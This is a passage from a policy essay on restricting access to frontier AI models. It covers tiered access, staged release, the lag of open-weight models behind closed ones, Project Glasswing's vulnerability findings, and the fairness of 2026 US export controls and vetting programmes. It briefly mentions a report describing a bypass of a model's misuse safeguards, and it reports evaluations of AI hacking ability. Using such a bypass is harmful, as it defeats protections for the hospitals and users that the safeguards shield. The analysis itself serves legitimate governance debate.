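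One alternative is to let everyone use the model and punish those who misuse it. This respects the innocent majority and works reasonably well for ordinary fraud, where courts can identify the culprit and order compensation. It works badly when nobody knows who did it, and Happe and colleagues note that the unpredictable behaviour of AI agents makes attacks harder to attribute. It also works badly when no compensation could repair the harm, as with deaths from an engineered epidemic.

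Another objection is that restricting access treats adults like children. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. By that standard, withholding a model that could help someone attack a hospital is not paternalistic, because it protects the patients rather than the user.

Other limits on AI are harder to defend. A model that refuses to discuss the risks of a legal drug with an adult who plans to take it protects him from his own choice. A model that refuses to tell a nurse what dose is toxic may also endanger the patient. The objection to paternalism is a weak argument against narrow limits on weapons and hacking, but it is a good reason not to extend them to every topic that sounds dangerous. It also favours vetting over flat refusal, since vetting lets an adult with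 a legitimate purpose explain it to someone who will take it seriously.

### Limits that rise with capability

These objections suggest that restrictions should be light for models that could do little damage and stricter for those that could do more. Toh and Jain call this proportionate accessibility and propose three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
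| Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Yes |
| Exploration | Research, development and business | Users who meet checks that tighten as capability rises | Sometimes |
| Frontier | The most capable systems and most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with records of use | No |

Four things determine a system's tier: its capability (*C*), how independently it acts (*A*), how serious its effects could be in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). Each points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

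*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A modest model that can work for long periods and take outside actions without approval would therefore go into the frontier tier because of its independence alone. Toh and Jain also define the breadth of access, *X*, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously), and set an upper limit on it:

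*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

The limit *B* stays the same or falls as capability, independence or possible harm increases, and stays the same or rises as a system's safety record improves. Toh and Jain want an independent body to assign the tiers, because laws change slowly and developers who assess their own models lack outside checks. They accept that restricting the top tier concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that the scheme would fail to control some models because they leak or are developed elsewhere.

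The principle is sound, but these rules apply it rather broadly. They mostly classify whole systems, although the dangerous part of a general model may be a small share of what it does. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably belong in the frontier tier, so people who now use it for accounting or translation would lose it unless they worked for a vetted organisation. Anthropic sells one model in two forms and restricts the risky capabilities in the public one, which burdens the innocent majority much less.

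The formula also leaves out benefit. Two equally dangerous models would get the same limit even if one could speed up malaria research and the other mainly made films. The UN committee's test for limiting the right to science is better here because a restriction must be the mildest that would work, and its burden must not outweigh its benefit. A strict limit could fail that test for the malaria model but pass it for the film model.

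The formula has no term for the strength of society's defences either. A model that could cripple hospitals becomes less dangerous once they have fixed the flaws it exploits, even though its capability has not changed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggested in 2023 that some models might become safe to release as society grew more resilient. A regulator that used the three tiers would need to reassess each model regularly and move it down a tier when defences had improved enough.

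## What does a delay buy, and how long can it last?

A staged release gives hospitals and software companies time to repair their systems before a dangerous model reaches everyone, but people who would have used the model lose its benefits in the meantime.

OpenAI made delayed release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its day. In February the company published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the others in May, August and November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. But in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original in November,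 it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

### How a capability spreads

Copying GPT-2 was cheap because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that recognises images with 93% accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the process with a formula:

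*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training, *f*<sub>h</sub> converts that money into computing operations, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts the operations into performance, *p*. Better chips improve *f*<sub>h</sub> and better algorithms improve *f*<sub>a</sub>. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing the image task needed about every nine months. Over four years, these trends together would cut the cost about 160-fold, close to the actual drop.

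As the cost of training falls, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same money buys a better model (the performance effect). Suppose a model that can break into hospital networks costs $100 million to train this year, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Training one would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. By then, a company that still spends $100 million will have a far more capable model, and the largest developers have been raising their spending.

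The leaders can use their better models for defence, for instance by fixing a flaw before someone with a weaker model finds it. Pilz and colleagues point out that this may not always work. Performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling, which lets others catch up. Some fields may favour attackers so strongly that a better model doesn't help defenders enough. For example, even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

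Open weights speed up the spread of AI capabilities because anyone can download a finished model instead of training one. A delay is therefore likely to lose much of its value when another developer releases the weights of a comparable model, which may happen years before a criminal group could afford to train one.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could train the staff who run power grids, build the new capability into security software, or plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many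 viruses, and stockpile protective equipment.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding a model back. Toner adds that better forecasts lengthen it, because people can start preparing before the model exists. Forecasts do this without denying anyone access.

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students sitting an exam and estimated each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

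1 / (1 + *e*<sup>δ − θ</sup>)

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out roughly level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

Most later estimates are shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) cover only hacking ability. The newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is based on when a publicly available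 closed model first reached each open model's score.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
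| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI had measured a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. But by Raschka's count, the lag was longer for Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026 (175 days) than for Llama 3.1 405B when Meta released it in 2024 (71 days). Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they did, and used those models to prepare, the buffer was longer than his figures suggest.

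A single figure can also hide large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July, Kimi K3, whose weights were due out that month, could finish the weakly defended network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish in April. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading US models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, the leading models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

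Hardware costs also slow the spread of the largest open models. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That is a bigger barrier for an amateur than for a criminal group that can rent computing power. The barrier may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year.

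### What defenders did with the time in 2026

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in early April 2026. Within a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

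Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic gave no repair total for its partners' software, but it gave one for the open-source software it scanned itself, which is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. By the model's estimate, more than 1,000 projects contained 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. For flaws of all severities, figures quoted on a security mailing list show 1,596 reported and 97 known to be repaired (Openwall, 2026).

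These figures come from the first weeks of the project and probably understate what it eventually achieved, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and some repair flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic found that many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code did much better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a security tool that ran on a public Claude model. This suggests that open-source software needed more people to check and write repairs at least as much as it needed a better model.

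Users must then install the repaired version. A published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Slow distribution can therefore waste part of the time that a delay provides.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. The weights became public on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), less than five months after Project Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic had predicted in *Expanding Project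 Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

Whether GLM-5.3 ended the defenders' head start depends on the comparison. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". But Lee and Barry estimate that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own results, reported by KIberblick, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the leading public models at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them, which may explain the difference. Defenders had probably lost most of their lead in finding flaws by September, but still had some time before the most capable attack tools became openly available.

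### When does a delay stop being worthwhile?

A delay is worthwhile as long as the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit people lose by waiting. In symbols, a delay of *t* months is better than immediate release if

(*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>t</sub>) × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of a disaster if the developer releases the model now, *P*<sub>t</sub> is the probability if it waits *t* months, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, and *b* is the benefit lost each month.

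Suppose a disaster would do 200 units of harm, and three months of repairs would cut its probability from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from 10 units to 2, a reduction of 8. If users lose 2 units of benefit for each month of delay, they lose 6 in total, so the delay is worthwhile. If the delay lasted five months with no further gain in safety, they would lose 10 units, more than the 8 units of expected harm it prevents.

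A delay can be better than immediate release and still be too long. The table uses the same invented numbers and assumes that defenders make the most urgent repairs first.

| Months of delay | Probability of disaster | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1% | 8 | 10 | −2 |

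The best delay here is two months, because a third month would prevent 1 unit of expected harm but cause 2 units of loss. Each month, a developer should ask whether one more month would do more good than harm, not just whether the whole delay has been worthwhile.

If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after one month, attackers can use it whatever the first developer does, so a second month of delay no longer prevents 3 units of harm. The useful delay shrinks from two months to one. Honest users also lose less by waiting, because they can use the rival's model, but even a small loss isn't justified if the delay prevents no harm. If the rival's model is clearly weaker at attacks, as GLM-5.3 seems to have been, withholding the stronger one can still prevent some harm.

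A rival's release does more damage when a defence works only once it is complete. If a repair takes three months and the rival publishes after two, users have lost 4 units of benefit and gained no safety. Developers should therefore compare the time a defence needs with the rival's likely lag before they delay a release. Many software repairs can be completed within four to seven months, but developing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

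In practice, nobody knows these numbers well. With a starting probability of 2% instead of 5%, waiting would prevent only 2 units of expected harm, equal to the benefit lost in a single month. With a harm of 2,000 units, the original reduction in probability would prevent 80, enough to justify a delay of almost 40 months. So two people can accept the rule and still disagree completely about a model, because they disagree about how likely or how bad the disaster is. A developer can make the decision less sensitive to these guesses by letting defenders use the model during the delay, which reduces the danger faster and loses less of the benefit.

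The rule also ignores who bears the cost of the delay, which may be patients with no other source of medical advice.

### Resilience or non-proliferation?

Some people think a temporary delay is not enough. Toner discusses a 2025 strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to deny malicious people access to potentially catastrophic AI indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and require safeguards against misuse. This approach is called non-proliferation, after the policy of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The case for it is strongest if a single successful attack could kill millions, because even a long delay would then only postpone the danger.

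Toner accepts that the danger is serious, but thinks indefinite control would fail because any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to build. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly have to expand from a few data centres to gaming computers. She is more hopeful about chip controls that limit who can build the newest models, because building them always takes a great deal of computing power.

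Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that limiting the spread of AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this approach, which they call resilience, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and browsers are better placed to stop the theft, and they work whichever model wrote the message. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call non-proliferation brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint".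 One leak of a model's weights can defeat it, whereas a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whichever model the attackers used.

Critics reply that defences improve too slowly. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI opposes open release of dangerous capabilities because, he argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can also stop millions more. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

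The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Overloaded maintainers and slow updates support Papadatos's point about speed, but GLM-5.3 shows that one company's restriction cannot hold for long while others publish comparable models. Toner agrees that resilience could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures, including non-proliferation. Both approaches therefore need governments to use the buffer well.

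For cyberattacks, a short restriction combined with a large repair effort is the most defensible policy. Biological weapons justify longer restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities, because defences take longer to build. Governments can also control the physical materials, because someone who wants to make a virus still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and suppliers can check who is ordering.

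Using a delay to build resilience can be unfair too, because the delay ends on the same day for everyone. JPMorgan may be able to repair its systems in weeks, while a district hospital in Malawi may need years. Paying people to repair open-source software would help both, since they may depend on the same code.

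## Were the access restrictions of 2026 fair?

JPMorgan could start repairing its systems early because Anthropic had chosen it, while most banks and nearly all hospitals had to wait. The rules for choosing changed several times during 2026, and the US government had increasing influence over them.

### From April to December

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It named 11 launch partners in Project Glasswing, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Outside the US, only Britain's AI Security Institute was known to have had access by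 the end of May, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reported reasons, security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied the shortage, telling Axios, "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

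On 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of talks with its partners and the government. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a list of countries from the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one the World Bank does not class as high-income.

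Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Selected Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, wherever they lived. The order followed a report describing a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic found that weaker public models could do what the report described. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

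The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls.

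In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies got access on 26 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. The Commerce Department allowed a public launch after its testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAIIreleased the model to the public on 9 July.

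The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer for Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but the two sides had to agree terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. The June order complicated the talks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's institute reportedly did not get it either. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with strong hacking abilities, had by then been available for anyone to download for almost two weeks.

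Access became easier in the autumn. In October, Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models and published what applicants must show. By December, organisations and individual security workers could apply to use Mythos 5.2 if they had a paid plan. The starting price was $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview in April.

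### How those left out responded

Joachim Nagel opened his April speech in Rome, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), with the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future has arrived but is unevenly distributed. His complaint about Mythos mainly concerned competition. Bloomberg interpreted it as an objection to reserving the model for a select group of large US corporations.

Switzerland's financial regulator, Finma, warned that "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of such models would put the whole financial system at risk, because attackers could exploit previously unknown flaws in almost all software at once. A regulator could accept both this warning and Nagel's position by giving access only to vetted banks, since Finma's warning concerned uncontrolled availability and Nagel also wanted to prevent misuse. Bloomberg's headline, *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access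 Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk*, nevertheless suggests that the two disagreed about giving banks access.

Singapore complained least. In May its digital minister told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos, knew of no local bank that had it, and could not test the model directly. But the minister also said that the more widely available GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities, and that open models would probably catch up within months (MDDI, 2026). After the June order, a member of parliament asked how Singapore would secure access in future. In an answer published on 7 July, the ministry said that few uses need a frontier model, that export controls would continue to affect access, and that Singapore would keep several suppliers (MDDI, 2026). Exclusion may therefore have harmed Singapore fairly little, though it is a rich country with a capable security agency and good relations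 with several AI companies.

The European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns (Euronews, 2026), but it objected to the June order on the grounds that security measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". European researchers disagreed about the remedy (The Decoder). Some wanted large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

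India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the broadest claim. Five days after the order, he told the G7 summit that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are. He concluded that access to frontier models for cybersecurity should be "broad and inclusive", according to the text on his office's website, PMINDIA. He also asked for the benefits of AI to reach every country of the Global South. But he described the countries entitled to these models as "democratic nations", a narrower group.

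The premise about shared security supports wider access than Modi asked for. Computers in a country without free elections can also spread an attack, and its hospitals need protection as much as India's do. A government's record matters if it might use the model against its own citizens. That would be a good reason to refuse its intelligence service but a poor one to refuse its water company, whose customers already have no say in who governs them.

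These governments wanted to join the group that had Mythos, and none of them asked for everyone to have it. Several had some bargaining power because they were allies or large markets. A poor country that was neither could use Modi's argument, but it was far less likely to get a meeting in San Francisco. The Indian Express column went further and objected to a private company making these choices at all.

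### Choosing by importance

Anthropic said it chose the partners it added in June by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If only a few organisations can go first, this is a fair way to choose them, because a repair to a widely used operating system also protects people who have never heard of Glasswing, including people in countries with no members.

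However, the test disadvantages small countries. Malawi has little more than 20 million people, so an attack that cut off all its electricity would fall far short of the figure. A company whose software runs power grids in many countries would meet it, which would help Malawi if its grid uses that software. But code written for one ministry or national bank would go unchecked.

Ranking applicants by size also makes sense only if something is scarce. Hospitals rank patients when they have too few beds, and Anthropic would have had to rank defenders if it had been short of computing power, but it said it was not. In that case, the number of members depended on how many organisations its staff could vet and how much risk each one added. A small grid operator that passed the vetting would add some protection and very little danger, without taking anyone else's place.

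The preference for large organisations was easiest to justify in April, when Anthropic had only begun to vet applicants, and became harder to justify each month after that. Anthropic seems to have accepted this. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and its later verification programme sets no minimum size for applicants to the lowest tier.

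### Choosing by security

Vetting is the selection rule most closely connected to the danger. A developer may fairly turn away a well-meaning company that has weak passwords, because a criminal can break into its account and use the model.

For the lowest tier of its verification programme, Anthropic asks an organisation to confirm that its staff need more than a password to log in and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic also checks the organisation's identity and aims to decide within two days. It asks for much more in the middle tier, which is for teams that test systems by attacking them. A company with its own testing team must usually show a recognised security certificate, a security section in its annual report, or a programme that has been running for at least a year and pays outsiders to report flaws. It must also prove the team's skill.

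These checks are reasonable, but a competent team in Lilongwe may have no certificates, which cost money. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by letting a small testing firm qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The firm would still have to pay for the two testers' certificates.

Anthropic at least lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI's equivalent programme was good in another way, because government applicants went through the same vetting as companies when it offered defenders a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

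### Choosing business partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Claude through their cloud services, were launch partners in Glasswing. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because they write and run software that much of the world depends on, and any list based on importance would include them. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, belongs on the list for the same reason.

JPMorgan's inclusion is harder to explain because it was the only bank among the named partners, and several European banks run systems of similar importance. Anthropic may have had a good reason to begin with one bank, or with one whose security it already knew, but its announcement didn't give one. A company can fairly let its business relationships affect the order in which it handles applicants, since it has already checked some of them, but those relationships don't justify making an equally important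 applicant wait for months.

One way to detect favouritism is to ask whether a member would have got in without any commercial tie to Anthropic. Outsiders could not tell, because the company did not name the organisations it added in June. It may have withheld the names because attackers might target a water company that they knew had Mythos. But it could have published how many members were in each country and industry, and how many applicants it had turned down.

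### Choosing by nationality

Under the June order, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who had worked on Fable 5's safeguards could not use the model. An unvetted American could have kept using it, if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. If the safeguards were too weak, American criminals could have exploited that too.

A better argument for the rule is that the US can arrest an attacker in Ohio but often cannot arrest one in Moscow. This difference is relevant, but it depends on where people are and whether their governments cooperate, so it would justify excluding an American in Moscow but not a Canadian in Seattle. Sobhan reports that the government was also worried about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies. That could justify excluding anyone connected with those agencies, but it gives little reason to exclude a Dutch hospital.

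Governments may also owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. If only 50 organisations could have had Mythos, the US government would have had some reason to protect American hospitals first. But that priority applies when access is scarce. It does not justify taking a model away from foreigners when their use leaves no less for Americans, unless that use puts Americans in danger.

Officials may have based the restrictions on nationality because of the law they had available. American export controls can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but they do not normally stop Americans at home from using it. This doesn't make the rule fairer, but it is a reason to pass a law that lets the government halt a dangerous model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports such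 a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

The rule was also expensive to follow. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every tool that might send requests to the two models and find out whether any foreign employee or contractor could use it. An American company with one Indian programmer might have had to redesign its software or deny her access to it.

Nationality is the hardest of the four selection rules to defend. Anthropic initially switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, so in practice unequal treatment by nationality began on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for US organisations only. Foreign members of Glasswing had to meet the same security requirements as US members, and some had been using Mythos to protect software that Americans also depend on.

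### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It does not cover the use of Chinese models from abroad through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of access that the American order cut off.

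The Chinese proposal would instead limit more lasting access. A Kenyan hospital could still send questions to a model in China, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model on the hospital's own computers. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. So the hospital could keep a Chinese model it had already downloaded.

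China's procedure was better than the American one in some respects. The commerce ministry published a list of technologies and said one aim was to prevent misuse, whereas the US government sent one company a letter that took effect the same day. But exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Licences also let officials decide case by case, and a published list does not show how they will decide. A foreign buyer could find a refusal as hard to challenge in Beijing as in Washington.

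### Was the procedure fair?

People who disagree about how much importance, security or citizenship should count may still agree on a fair way to decide. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin took this approach to health care in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). They asked when patients should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment as legitimate, and arrived at four conditions:

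1. The insurer makes its decisions and its reasons public.
2. Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
3. Patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer revises its rules in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the insurer meets the first three conditions.

The second condition needs some adjusting for AI. An insurer refuses to cover an expensive drug because paying for it would leave less money for other patients, whereas a developer with enough computing power refuses an applicant mainly because of the harm that might follow. The relevant reasons therefore concern how dangerous the access would be and how much good the applicant could do with it.

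| Restriction | Public reasons | Relevant reasons | Appeal | Outside enforcement of fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June | A general aim and a rough test; most members unnamed | Mostly | None announced | None announced |
| The June order | No detailed reasons | Weak, because it selected by nationality | None announced for users; the company negotiated | None announced |
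| GPT-5.6 preview | Security in general; no published test for approving customers | Impossible to judge without the test | None announced | None announced |
| Cyber Verification Program, December | Detailed criteria and target times | Mostly | A new application to the same company after seven days | None announced |

Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition requires someone to make sure that whoever imposes a limit does so fairly. The US government enforced its June order, but that alone doesn't meet the condition, and none of the four restrictions had an announced system for checking fairness.

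The government's failure to publish its reasons did the most damage in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the administration had only recently begun to repair relations with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its software unconditionally. Without published reasons, users could not tell whether the restriction was a security measure or a punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government had a wider concern about powerful models, but people should not have to infer a government's motives from how it treats another company.

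The verification programme comes much closer to meeting the conditions. An applicant can read the criteria, prepare the evidence and find out roughly how long the decision will take. But Anthropic does not promise to explain a refusal, and without an explanation an applicant will find it hard to know what to fix before reapplying. The company also reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government, and does not publish how the government decides. A foreign electricity company that fails this review may never learn whether it was refused because of its password security or because of the country it is based in.

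A fairer procedure would be fairly simple. If Anthropic refused access to a Kenyan power company, it would tell the company in writing which requirement the company had failed, and a panel not involved in the first decision would hear an appeal within two weeks. Each year, an independent auditor would examine a sample of decisions, check whether similar applicants had received similar treatment, and publish the results. A developer might have to keep some details secret so that criminals could not imitate a genuine applicant, but the auditor could see them.

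A procedure that works for an insurer can be unfair to foreigners. Patients belong to the insurance plan, and citizens can press their legislature to regulate it. The Kenyan company has neither kind of influence over Anthropic or the US government, so a right of appeal limited to Americans would exclude the people with the fewest other ways to object.

A procedure also cannot settle everything. A developer could publish a rule that favours organisations serving over 100 million people, explain it, and hear every appeal against it, yet the rule would still disadvantage Malawi. Fair-minded people might disagree about whether that is acceptable, because some want to protect the most people and others want to protect those with the weakest defences.

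### Emergencies, speed and secrecy

Appeals and written reasons take time, and officials may have to act within hours. Publishing the details of a weakness can also teach attackers how to use it. A government could not wait for a hearing in the sort of emergency Finma feared, a sudden wave of attacks on almost all software.

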